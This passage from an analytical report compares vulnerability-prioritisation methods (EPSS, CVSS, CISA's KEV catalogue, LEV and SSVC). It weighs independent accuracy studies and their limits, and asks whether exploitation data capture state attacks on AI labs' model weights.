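The accuracy measure shows how well a version puts exploited flaws at the top of its ranking. For the first three versions, it is the area under a curve that plots efficiency against coverage as a team works down the list. The average of the efficiency at each exploited flaw is nearly the same and easier to calculate. For example, if attackers exploit two flaws on a list of ten and a model ranks those two first and fourth, efficiency is 1 out of 1 at the first and 2 out of 4 at the second. The model scores (1.00 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or 0.75. Ranking them first and second would score 1. On a long list, a random order scores about the same as the share of flaws that attackers exploit.

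Empirical Security doesn't name the measure it used for versions 4 and 5, but its description fits this one. The company says random guessing would score around 0.025, which would mean attackers exploited about 2.5% of the flaws in the test, or some 8,000 out of 318,000. Version 5 scored 0.633, which is 23% higher than version 4's score on the same data. Both scores are far better than chance but well short of a perfect 1.0.

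Version 3's 0.779 doesn't show that it was better than its successors, because it comes from a test three and a half years earlier, with different flaws and a narrower record of attacks. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years of use. The same post describes changes to the inputs, including mentions of flaws on hundreds of websites. The model also uses information from the CVE catalogue as a backup to NIST's analysis, which is useful now that NIST no longer analyses every flaw.

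EPSS's developers have compared it with CVSS by how many flaws a team would have to fix using each. In the December 2022 test, fixing every flaw with a CVSS base score of 7 or more meant fixing 58.1% of all CVEs, and covered 82.1% of the exploited ones. EPSS version 3 reached almost the same coverage by selecting 7.3% of CVEs. When version 4 came out, the same CVSS rule selected 50.7% of CVEs and covered 74.6% of the exploited ones, while version 4 reached roughly that coverage with 6% of CVEs. About 6% of the flaws selected by the CVSS rule had a recorded attack in the following month, compared with 47% of those selected by version 4.

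Empirical Security builds EPSS, and also sells paid support with more frequent updates and a separate forecasting service called Foundation. In *Empirical Foundation*, its advertisement for that service, the company calls EPSS "the floor" and points out that the free model lacks the live attack data that Foundation includes. The company therefore has an interest both in EPSS looking good and in customers wanting something better. Outsiders can't rerun its tests of EPSS because, as Koscinski and colleagues note, FIRST doesn't share the data, the model or the code. But several research groups have checked the published scores against other records of exploitation.

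### What the score leaves out

EPSS does not estimate the damage an attack would do or account for an organisation's own defences. A flaw has the same score on the server that stores a lab's model weights as on the computer that runs the cafeteria menu. EPSS's makers say that nobody should treat it as a complete picture of risk.

The probability also covers attacks anywhere the sensors can observe, not just attacks on a particular company. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on a machine. If a server has ten flaws with a probability of 5% each, and the chances are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Because those attacks could happen on anyone's servers, the chance of an attack on this server may be far lower, or higher if a government has targeted its owner.

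EPSS doesn't score flaws that lack a CVE number. In principle, a team could have used the 2019 formula on a flaw that only it knew about, but FIRST gave up that option when it moved to a central model. EPSS therefore misses badly configured machines and mistakes in software that a lab wrote for its own use, as well as undisclosed zero-days, which no ranking of CVEs can cover. A company that builds much of its own infrastructure could have many flaws in its in-house software.

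Jacobs and colleagues describe further gaps in the attack records used for version 3. A sensor can't recognise an attack for which nobody has written a signature. Most sensors sit where company networks meet the internet, so they are poor at detecting attacks that start inside a network or need physical access. Jacobs and colleagues think it plausible that the records represent mass exploitation, but that would still leave out other attacks, most obviously targeted operations by states. They also note that attackers could post misleading material to shift the scores, or favour flaws with low scores because defenders neglect them. As of 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had done either.

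EPSS can give a low probability to a flaw that attackers are known to be exploiting. FIRST explains that EPSS is "pre-threat intelligence", for use when there is no evidence of attacks (explanation reproduced in full in Mell and Spring, 2025, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*). When the developers tried adding recent exploitation as an input, it became so dominant that the model gave low scores to every flaw without recorded attacks, including those that attackers were likely to use next. A team that follows EPSS alone could therefore leave a flaw open while attackers are using it. FIRST advises that evidence of exploitation should override the EPSS score.

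### CERT/CC's objections and the replies

The most detailed public criticism of EPSS came in 2022 from Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates warnings about software flaws. Spring, who reviewed version 2, knew the project well because he belonged to FIRST's EPSS group, but he had also co-created an alternative, SSVC.

His first objection was secrecy, since only a handful of people could examine the code and data. The group as a whole had no formal control over the model, and the companies that donated data could stop donating it or start charging for it.

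The second objection was that the phrase "the probability that a software vulnerability will be exploited in the wild" promises more than the data can support. Spring spelled out what he took each part to mean:

| Part of the phrase | Meaning in practice |
|---|---|
| A software vulnerability | A CVE with a version 3 CVSS rating in the US national database |
| Exploited | A sensor matches an attempt over the network to a signature |
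| In the wild | On the network of a Fortinet or AlienVault contributor that shares its data |
| In the next 30 days | The period that the developers chose when training the model |

By his account, only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so the sensors could not record attacks on the other 90%. He guessed that the monitored networks mostly belonged to midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America with ordinary office systems. An organisation with a similar network could benefit from EPSS, but on a very different network, the signatures' coverage might be worse than random. He gave the example of internet-connected devices, whose flaws often had low scores even when attackers were exploiting them. An AI lab has an ordinary office network, but also large clusters of specialised computers that may have little in common with the machines on the monitored networks.

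The EPSS group published a list of answers to common questions within days, and Spring revised his post to reflect it and to correct factual errors, including the name of a data supplier. The group explained that EPSS was meant for flaws "just below the obvious", which narrowed its purpose but didn't settle his complaint about the data. The 2023 paper went further by naming four suppliers with hundreds of thousands of sensors between them, publishing test results, and acknowledging the dependence on signatures and network traffic. Version 4 then added records from malware and individual computers, which should reduce the bias towards network attacks.

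EPSS's developers have answered the objection to secrecy less fully. They say that companies donate proprietary data on the understanding that only the scores become public, and that a fully open model would have less data to learn from. Empirical Security has promised long-term support, which makes a sudden end to the scores less likely but leaves EPSS more dependent on one company.

Spring still thought EPSS suited organisations that already had a good inventory of their machines and could cope with emergencies. He suggested feeding a high score into SSVC or the CVSS threat metrics as a sign that attacks were likely. For a team without a good inventory, he thought building one was a better use of time than adopting EPSS.

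### The KEV catalogue

KEV lists flaws that attackers are already known to have exploited, so it needs no forecast. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots. Scanning for a flaw, security research and published demonstrations don't count.

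CISA gets its evidence from software makers, security companies, researchers, other governments and its own investigations of break-ins. Staff leave a flaw off the list if they doubt the report, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that established the list. When the evidence is good, they aim to add the flaw within 24 hours.

These conditions keep the list short. It held 1,228 flaws in December 2024, or about 0.5% of all CVEs. In the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues, fixing only the flaws on KEV gave an efficiency of 53.2% but a coverage of 5.9%. Coverage was low partly because CISA restricts KEV to products that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, and its staff review the evidence, whereas the EPSS sensors count any attempt that matches a signature. The test counted attacks in a single month, and CISA almost never removes a flaw from the list, so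 the nearly half of entries with no recorded attacks that month were not necessarily mistakes.

A larger limitation is that CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have used it. In August 2026 it added a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that companies use to manage network traffic and remote access. Citrix had released the patch on 30 June, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), so a company that patched only the flaws on KEV would have left this one open for eight weeks. Two of the other flaws that CISA added that day dated from 2015. CISA lists old flaws when it gets good evidence that attackers have used them, whether or not attacks are still going on, because some organisations never installed the patch.

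For US civilian agencies, a flaw's appearance on KEV starts a clock. Under the 2021 order they had two weeks to fix a flaw whose CVE number dated from 2021 or later, and six months for an older one. In June 2026 CISA replaced that order with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) lists four factors that now set the deadline: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for managing vulnerabilities, gives the deadlines for the 16 possible combinations. These are some of them:

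| On KEV | Machine exposed | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

When CISA tested the rules on data from one large agency, 1% of the flaws on the agency's machines fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the full timetable. The directive doesn't bind private companies directly, but FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for US government use, has told suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

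The directive resembles CISA's SSVC tree, but its criteria include a system's exposure to the internet instead of the system's importance. A flaw on an internal server therefore has the same deadline whether or not the server stores model weights. A lab that adopted the directive's timetable would have to add its own rule for its most important machines.

Even a short list with deadlines doesn't ensure that organisations fix the flaws on it. Tenable cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a fix was 43 days.

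### Estimating what the lists have missed

Some flaws are missing from KEV because CISA hasn't heard about the attacks, and EPSS may give the same flaws too low a score. In May 2025 Mell and Spring proposed a way to find them, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). Mell had worked on it at NIST, and Spring had by then moved to CISA. LEV uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that sensors have already recorded an attack on it:

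- LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of one 30-day period, and the first period starts when the flaw receives its first score. If the last period is incomplete, the formula reduces its score in proportion to the days elapsed. For example, a score of 0.08 counts as 0.08 × 21/30, or about 0.06, after 21 days.

Mell and Spring apply the formula to CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in. Over 20 periods, its EPSS score started at zero, peaked at 0.16 and then mostly stayed near 0.05. The probability of no recorded attack in any period is 0.95⁸ × 0.94⁴ × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84, or 0.30, so its LEV is 0.70. A team that checked only the daily EPSS score would have seen at most 0.16.

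Mell and Spring suggest that a team take the highest of three numbers for each flaw: its current EPSS score, its LEV, and a value of 1 if it is on KEV. CISA and others who keep lists of exploited flaws could also investigate flaws with a high LEV that aren't on their lists. Mell and Spring found several hundred flaws with an LEV of almost 1, many of them missing from the lists they checked.

LEV's margin of error is unknown, because measuring it would require data on when attackers first exploited each flaw, and no such data set is public. NIST has asked companies to provide one. LEV also can't replace KEV. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 included no more than about 60% of the flaws on KEV. Because so many flaws have a low probability of exploitation, attackers will still exploit a good number of them, and LEV can't identify which ones.

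LEV may also not be a minimum, as the formula's "at least" implies. Mell and Spring argue that it is one because EPSS doesn't account for past exploitation, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. But version 3 of EPSS did include KEV membership among its inputs, so it accounted for some past exploitation. More seriously, the formula treats each period as a new chance of a first attack, which can make LEV too high. Suppose that 20 similar flaws each score 5% every month, and that attackers exploit the same one each time. The monthly forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but after 20 months attackers have used only one of the 20 flaws, while LEV gives each a 64% probability of having been exploited.

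The attack records suggest that this happens often. Of the 12,243 CVEs with any recorded attack in the six and a half years to December 2022, almost 8,000 had one in that final month. Mell and Spring added up the LEV values of all CVEs in January 2025 and got an expected total of 39,925 exploited flaws, or 14.6%. The sensors had recorded attacks on only 6.4% by the end of 2022. The two years between the counts explain some of the gap, and Mell and Spring warn that the scores for older flaws are less accurate. They also list a false assumption of independence as one of the errors that could affect LEV. Until someone tests LEV, a high value is a good reason to look for evidence of attacks, though it only weakly suggests that any took place.

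## What the comparisons of ranking methods found

Several research groups have tested ranking methods by using each one to choose flaws to fix, then counting how many of those flaws attackers used. EPSS's developers ran the first such tests and reported that EPSS did much better than CVSS. Independent researchers have found a less consistent advantage, and their results depend heavily on which record of attacks they treat as correct.

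### The developers' own tests

EPSS's developers reported in 2021 that its first version, which forecast attacks in the twelve months after disclosure, had a ROC AUC of 0.838. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), a framework for securing companies' wide-area networks, still cites this figure. ROC AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen exploited flaw higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5. The measure can make a model look better than it is when exploitation is rare. If attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, a value of 0.84 means that the average exploited flaw ranks below 16% of the other 950. A team would fix those 152 flaws first for no benefit.

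EPSS's developers later switched to measuring coverage and efficiency. In their December 2022 test, an EPSS threshold of 8.8% and a CVSS threshold of 7 gave almost the same coverage, but efficiency was 45.5% for EPSS and 3.9% for CVSS.

The test was a real forecast, because the developers trained the model on data from earlier months. But the same companies' sensors supplied both the training data and the answers, so the test couldn't measure how well EPSS predicts attacks that those sensors tend to miss. The test also compared EPSS with a CVSS rule that few teams could follow, because it selects more than half of all flaws.

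### Choosing one flaw in twenty

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared CVSS and EPSS on the flaws published in NIST's database during two periods. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, removed flaws already on KEV, and selected the top 5% of the rest by each method. They then checked which flaws CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days.

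| | 17 March to 31 December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each method chose | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| On both lists | 2 | 2 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from a random choice | 2 | 0.6 |

For 2025, EPSS did about eight times better than chance, and CVSS two and a half times better. EPSS caught 14 flaws that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught 3 that EPSS missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. That calculation treats the flaws as independent, which they may not be, since several flaws in one product can be added to KEV together. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance tests for this reason. In early 2026 the two methods differed by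 a single flaw, which is far too small a difference to show that either was better.

Both methods missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed. Even with the budget doubled to 10%, neither would have caught more than half in either period. For 2025, the EPSS list would have contained 20 of the 40 flaws and the CVSS list 9. For early 2026, the EPSS list would still have contained 3 of the 11 and the CVSS list 5.

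Only about one in 120 flaws on the 2025 EPSS list reached KEV, whereas nearly half of the flaws that EPSS selected in the developers' test had recorded attacks. Most of that gap comes from the different measures of success. CISA adds so few flaws to KEV that even a list containing all 40 of them would have had an efficiency of 2.1%.

The 30-day wait also left out most of the flaws that ended up on KEV. For 2025, 92 flaws were already listed on day 30, and 40 joined later. When Martinuz and Ceravolo moved the decision to day 7, CISA had already listed 70 flaws and would list another 60 in the next 180 days. For early 2026, the figures were 27 and 16. A team that reviewed its rankings once a month would therefore have been too late for many of these flaws, whichever score it used, and would have done better to check KEV every day.

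Among the 60 flaws for 2025 that were not yet on KEV at day 7, EPSS caught 23 and CVSS caught 14. Among the 16 for early 2026, EPSS caught 6 and CVSS caught 5.

### Filling a list from a tie

The CVSS result for early 2026 depended on how the researchers chose among flaws with the same score. The list had 758 places, and the numbers were as follows:

- 169 flaws scored above 9.8, and CISA later added 1 of them to KEV.
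- That left 758 − 169 = 589 places.
- 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8, and CISA later added 4 of them to KEV.

CVSS gives no reason to prefer one of the 1,434 tied flaws to another. CISA later listed four of them. A choice of 589 could have missed all four, for a total of 1, or included them all, for a total of 5. Choosing at random would have given an average total of 1 + 589 × 4 ÷ 1,434, or about 2.6.

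Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided beforehand to take the earliest published flaws first. The last places went to flaws published on 11 February. Three of the four had been published earlier, so they made the list, but the fourth was published on 11 March and did not. CVSS finished with 4 flaws, one more than EPSS, because of this date rule, which is unrelated to severity.

For 2025 the tie was even larger, with 3,743 flaws tied for 1,678 places. Depending on which of them were chosen, CVSS could have caught between 3 and 9 of the 40 flaws. EPSS caught 16, so the tie doesn't explain its lead in that period. EPSS has much finer scores, and no more than 19 flaws tied at the cutoff in any of the 30-day tests.

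A security team that sorts its own flaws by CVSS score and works down the list faces the same problem. If its software lists tied flaws from oldest to newest, the new ones come last. In both periods, the tie-breaking rule determined which flaws filled more than three quarters of the CVSS list. Koscinski and colleagues found similar ties among 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Their top 20 by CVSS grew to 198 when they included every flaw that tied with the twentieth.

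### When the scores change

A flaw's position can also change within weeks. CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025, made both lists in the day-7 test. It had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an organisation other than NIST and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, which was enough for the top 5%. By day 30, NIST had published a CVSS score of 8.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave NIST's scores precedence, so the flaw dropped off the CVSS list, although its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 11 March 2026.

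NIST had supplied fewer than a third of the CVSS scores the researchers used. When they ignored the other scores and ranked flaws without a NIST score last, the CVSS list for 2025 caught 1 of the 40 flaws instead of 5, and the list for early 2026 caught none of the 11. A lab that accepts only NIST's scores would therefore rank new flaws badly, and the problem is likely to get worse now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score.

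The EPSS ranking also changed over time. Among flaws eligible at both dates, 13.5% of the 2025 EPSS list was new by day 30, compared with 24.6% of the CVSS list. Lower in the rankings, however, some flaws moved much further under EPSS than under CVSS.

### How much warning EPSS gives

Koscinski and colleagues looked up the EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws on KEV at the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 244 (19.9%) reached a probability of 50%, and 102 (8.3%) reached 90%. Another 275 (22.4%) had no EPSS score before the listing. The researchers concluded that EPSS "rarely predicted exploitability".

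That conclusion is too strong, because 50% is a very high threshold for a forecast of a rare event. A flaw with a probability below 10% can still be near the top of a team's list. Monthly scores also don't show a rise that happens a few days before the listing. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because a team that relied on EPSS would have had no warning about more than a fifth of these flaws.

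SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) applied lower thresholds to the 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025. About 83% had an EPSS score when a team would have had to decide. A threshold of 1% would have caught roughly a third of the 245 flaws, and a threshold of 10% roughly a fifth. The post also says that the 10% threshold misses half of KEV, which contradicts its figure of a fifth caught. Even if the threshold missed only half, it would leave a team with many flaws that it had judged unlikely to matter.

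One of the missed flaws, known as MongoBleed, was in the MongoDB database program. Its EPSS probability was close to zero although attackers were already using it. According to its CVSS values, an attacker could read data over the network without logging in, but could not change anything. These values give a base score of 7.5, well below the 9.8 cutoff in the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo. Neither score would have put the flaw near the top of a list, even though a lab guarding model weights fears data theft most.

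Gordeychik (2026), in *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, measured how early the warnings came. The study took 308 flaws for which public evidence eventually called for an urgent patch, and checked whether EPSS had crossed a threshold beforehand:

| EPSS threshold | Flaws with an early warning | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 of 308 (19%) | About 440 | 21 days |
| 95% | 17 of 308 (6%) | About 53 | 19 days |

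Three weeks is enough time to install most patches, so EPSS was useful for the flaws it flagged. But at either threshold, EPSS gave no warning for more than four fifths of the urgent flaws. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* also argues that scores often cross a team's threshold only after other evidence has confirmed the risk. Nucleus sells a product that gathers such evidence, so it has an interest in that view.

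These delays matter for judging other comparisons. If researchers look up today's EPSS score for a flaw that attackers used last year, the score may include information that only became available after the attack, which would make EPSS look better at predicting attacks than it was.

### What counts as an exploited flaw

Most of the independent studies treat a KEV listing as proof that a flaw was exploited, which is reasonable. They also treat the absence of a listing as a sign that the flaw wasn't exploited, which is not reasonable, because CISA's listing conditions exclude some flaws that attackers have used. For example, Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, writes in *KEVology* that CISA had not listed the Windows flaw behind the BlackLotus malware by early 2026 because there was no simple fix it could order agencies to apply.

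Other lists of exploited flaws are much longer than KEV. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, counted 1,513 flaws on KEV in February 2026 and 4,599 on a list kept by the security company VulnCheck, which includes all of CISA's. They also checked reports that volunteers had shared online and found 14 exploited flaws that had been missing from such lists in August 2025. According to Gordeychik, VulnCheck added 888 flaws to its list during 2025, while CISA added 245 to KEV. Both added 196 of the same flaws that year, and VulnCheck typically added them about two days earlier.

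Sensor records cover even more exploited flaws. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* reports that 94% of the flaws with evidence of exploitation are not on KEV. A test that relies on KEV counts each of those flaws as a mistake if a method chooses it. This probably makes EPSS look worse than it is, because its developers trained it to predict the attacks that sensors record, including those on flaws that CISA has no reason to list.

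The effect is plain when the same three rules face two different records of attacks. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, took 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. They found 90 that security companies had publicly reported as exploited. Their results look very different from those of the developers, who used sensor records:

| Rule | Coverage, sensor records | Efficiency, sensor records | Coverage, company reports | Efficiency, company reports |
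|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 82.1% | 3.9% | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | 82.0% | 45.5% | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| On KEV | 5.9% | 53.2% | 86.7% | 74.3% |

KEV had the worst coverage when tested against attacks recorded by sensors, but almost the best when tested against security companies' reports. Sensors record attacks on thousands of flaws that CISA never adds to KEV. Security companies report the attacks they consider important, and CISA uses evidence from the same companies to decide what to add. Agreement between KEV and the reports is therefore a poor guide to how many exploited flaws both have missed. The tests also covered different sets of flaws, so the choice of attack record doesn't explain all of the difference.

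The company reports are probably closer to what a lab worries about, because somebody investigated the attacks and found them worth describing. But the reports covered only 90 flaws, and Shimizu and Hashimoto used the EPSS scores and KEV entries of 30 April 2023, the last day of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. Their test shows which lists contained the reported flaws, but not which list a team could have used to spot them in time.

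A KEV listing also gives little information about how an intruder could use a flaw. Beardsley calculated that only 483 of the 1,488 flaws on KEV in January 2026, or 32%, would let an attacker break straight into a network from outside. This count included only flaws that attackers can use over the network without a login or a victim's help, and that let them alter data at will. Attackers would use the rest for other steps in an attack, or would have to wait for someone to open a file or visit a web page. This definition also excludes MongoBleed, which only exposes data, so a lab that wanted to sort KEV entries by their danger to its weights would need a different filter.

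### Combining KEV, EPSS and CVSS

Since each method misses flaws that another catches, researchers have tried combining them. Shimizu and Hashimoto proposed a two-step filter. A team first selects flaws that are on KEV or have an EPSS probability of at least 8.8%. Of these, it urgently repairs those with a CVSS score of 7 or more and only monitors the rest.

In their test, this filter had a coverage of 85.6% and an efficiency of 9.1%. The researchers emphasise that this is 18 times the efficiency of using CVSS alone, with about 95% less urgent work. But their own results show that KEV alone did better on both measures. Working back from the percentages gives the approximate size of each list:

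| Method | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | About 16,000 | 81 |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | About 900 | 44 |
| KEV | About 105 | 78 |
| Combined filter | About 850 | 77 |

Adding EPSS to KEV caught 7 more exploited flaws, for a total of 85. The CVSS step then removed 8, leaving one fewer than KEV alone, for roughly eight times as much work as KEV alone. KEV caught 41 exploited flaws that EPSS missed, and EPSS caught 7 that KEV missed. Shimizu and Hashimoto say that "neither KEV nor EPSS captures individually" these 48 flaws, but one of the two methods caught each of them.

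The CVSS step is hard to justify for a lab. Shimizu and Hashimoto thought most of the eight flaws it removed deserved a lower priority, for example because an attacker needed a user's help. But by their own measure, attackers had used all eight. They acknowledge that the filter may have wrongly removed two, which attackers could reach over the network. The need for a user's help is also weak protection, because a patient intruder can send an engineer a convincing email.

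In Martinuz and Ceravolo's results, adding a second ranking method helped about as much as choosing more flaws with the better one. If a team had fixed every flaw on either the CVSS list or the EPSS list for 2025, it would have fixed 3,570 flaws and caught 19 of the 40. Using EPSS alone with a 10% budget, it would have fixed 3,837 and caught 20. For early 2026, the two lists together contained 1,381 flaws and 5 of the 11, while CVSS alone needed 1,515 to catch the same number. Using both still has an advantage, because nobody knows beforehand which method will be better.

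The case for adding EPSS to KEV is stronger, because a high EPSS score can warn a team about a flaw that CISA hasn't listed. The test by Shimizu and Hashimoto gives this modest support, since EPSS added 7 flaws that had been reported as exploited, along with several hundred that no company had reported as exploited.

Gordeychik tried another combination, which raises a flaw's priority as public evidence accumulates, such as a maker's warning, exploit code or a report of attacks. In a simulation, teams that used this approach and could fix 10, 20 or 40 flaws a week patched 35% to 53% of the 2025 KEV flaws by the day CISA listed them. This required extra work, because the teams took on between 2.6 and 7.7 flaws for each one that reached KEV, depending on how early they reacted. The simulation assumed that every repair takes equally long and that the organisation runs every affected product,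 so a real team's results could be quite different.

### Methods that disagree

Other studies have compared the scores with each other. Such comparisons show whether the choice of method matters, but not which method is right. Koscinski and colleagues scored Microsoft flaws from April to July 2024 with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four methods.

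The researchers also used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two methods put a flaw in the same category than they would by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The values for pairs of methods ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. These values make the disagreement look more complete than it was, because the researchers sorted most of the numerical scores into ten bands of equal width. Nearly all EPSS scores fall in the lowest band, while most CVSS scores fall in the upper half, so two methods could rank flaws in the same order and still have a kappa of 0. When the researchers compared the rankings instead, they found a weak to moderate link between CVSS and EPSS.

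Thirteen of the 600 flaws were on KEV. EPSS gave only one of the 13 a probability above 10%. Twelve had a CVSS score of at least 7, but so did more than half of all the flaws in the sample. SSVC also rated the 13 highly when the researchers assumed that the affected systems were important, but this was inevitable because they had used KEV membership to answer SSVC's question about exploitation.

Hellsten and colleagues summarise a larger study by Tan and colleagues, which found no clear link between CVSS severity and EPSS probability across about 132,000 flaws. Hellsten and colleagues' own study compared methods on a model of a Ukrainian power company's network, based on the 2015 cyberattack that cut off electricity to up to 225,000 customers. Its data held 659 records of flaws in 27 software products. SSVC rated 621 of the records as Track, the lowest priority, and only two as Act.

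Of these records, 113 had scores from both versions 2 and 3 of CVSS as well as from the other methods. EPSS agreed fairly well with IronMiner, a private scoring service from the arms company Lockheed Martin, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order). Both correlated only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC agreed little with any of them. Even the two versions of CVSS differed by an average of 1.5 points for the same flaw.

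Several of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, but the study doesn't claim that IronMiner is the best method. It has no data on which flaws attackers used, so it can't show which ranking would have protected the company. It does show that two teams defending the same network could reasonably start with quite different repairs.

CVSS and EPSS scores may also be poor indicators of how easily someone could write an exploit. *FORGE* (2026) describes an AI system that tried to exploit 603 published flaws and had at least basic success with 409 of them, or 67.8%. The success rate was about the same for flaws with high and low CVSS or EPSS scores. However, the system attacked small programs built for the test, which are easier targets than real products. A low EPSS score can also still be accurate for a flaw that is easy to exploit, because attackers may have no reason to use it.

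### Other networks and a newer EPSS

None of these studies used an AI lab's systems. Except for the power company study, they covered either one vendor's products or every flaw published in a period. A lab uses only some of that software, so perhaps a handful of the 40 flaws that reached KEV late in the 2025 test would have affected it. Even a method that was clearly better across 38,000 flaws might make no difference to one lab in a given year. A lab can check this by applying each method to its own past flaws, using the scores from that time, though it will probably have too few known attacks to reach a firm answer.

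The independent results also come from older versions of EPSS. Shimizu and Hashimoto used version 3, and Martinuz and Ceravolo used version 4. FIRST began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026, after the last decision date in Martinuz and Ceravolo's study. It adds a modified form of a measure that Akhoundali and colleagues developed, which tracks how popular exploit code is on GitHub by counting, for example, how many people have bookmarked or copied it. This could raise a flaw's score before the sensors record attacks, but it could also raise the scores of flaws that interest researchers more than criminals.

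As of early December 2026, the only published test of version 5 appears to be the one by Empirical Security, and it is not independent. A test with a 180-day follow-up, like Martinuz and Ceravolo's, could not finish before 12 December, even if it used the scores from version 5's first day.

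## Whether exploitation data say anything about state attackers

The tests of CVSS, EPSS and KEV counted a method as successful when it picked flaws that somebody later recorded as exploited. A lab that worries about governments needs to know whether those records include attacks by governments. The argument that exploit prediction fails against states has four premises:

- EPSS learns from sensors that mainly see widespread attacks.
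- A quiet intrusion may leave no record anywhere.
- The forecast covers the whole internet and not one prized target.
- A zero-day has no score.

### What the sensors see

EPSS's developers documented the bias towards widespread attacks. Jacobs and colleagues say their sensors are poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial control systems, medical devices and cars. For example, they think their data are unlikely to show any attacks on a flaw in the remote locks of certain cars.

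Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of targets matters so much. Suppose that one network in every thousand has a sensor that contributes data. An attacker who tries a flaw on *n* networks chosen at random then has a chance of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of meeting at least one sensor:

| Networks attacked | Chance of meeting a sensor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 600 | 45% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

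The one-in-a-thousand share is invented, but any small share would give the same pattern. The record will almost certainly include a criminal who attacks everybody and omit a spy who attacks one lab.

The developers' accuracy tests can't reveal this gap. If a government exploited 50 flaws in December 2022 and no sensor detected it, the test counted all 50 as unexploited and their low EPSS scores as good forecasts. Version 4's malware records should help, but new malware that a state writes for a single target may not appear in them either.

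### Attacks that nobody records

The evidence for undetected intrusions comes from interviews and cases that were discovered late. RAND reports that most "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, patient attackers such as state groups, go years without discovery. It concludes that anyone relying only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how common and feasible advanced attacks are.

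Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, describes the SolarWinds attack in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. From 2019, a group thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, a software company. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The attackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and controlled each of those intrusions by hand. They had access for an estimated 14 months before anyone caught them. A better ranking of known flaws would not have helped, because the victims let the attackers in by promptly installing an official update.

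Attacks are also hard to detect on "edge devices", the routers, firewalls and similar equipment where a company's network meets the internet. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders on laptops and servers. They think their count of attacks on edge devices is too low for this reason.

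KEV depends less on sensors than EPSS does, because CISA also draws on investigations of break-ins. CISA can therefore list a flaw that a state has used against a few organisations, but only if one of them notices the attack.

Lockheed Martin's IronMiner also uses investigators' findings. Hellsten and colleagues report that it estimates how likely a flaw is to be on KEV by combining 26 indicators from sources such as threat reports and government warnings. It gives a high score to 87.3% of the flaws on KEV, which is unsurprising because it was trained to recognise them. IronMiner can use what investigators have published about state groups but, like CISA, it has no data on attacks that nobody has detected.

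### One forecast for the whole internet

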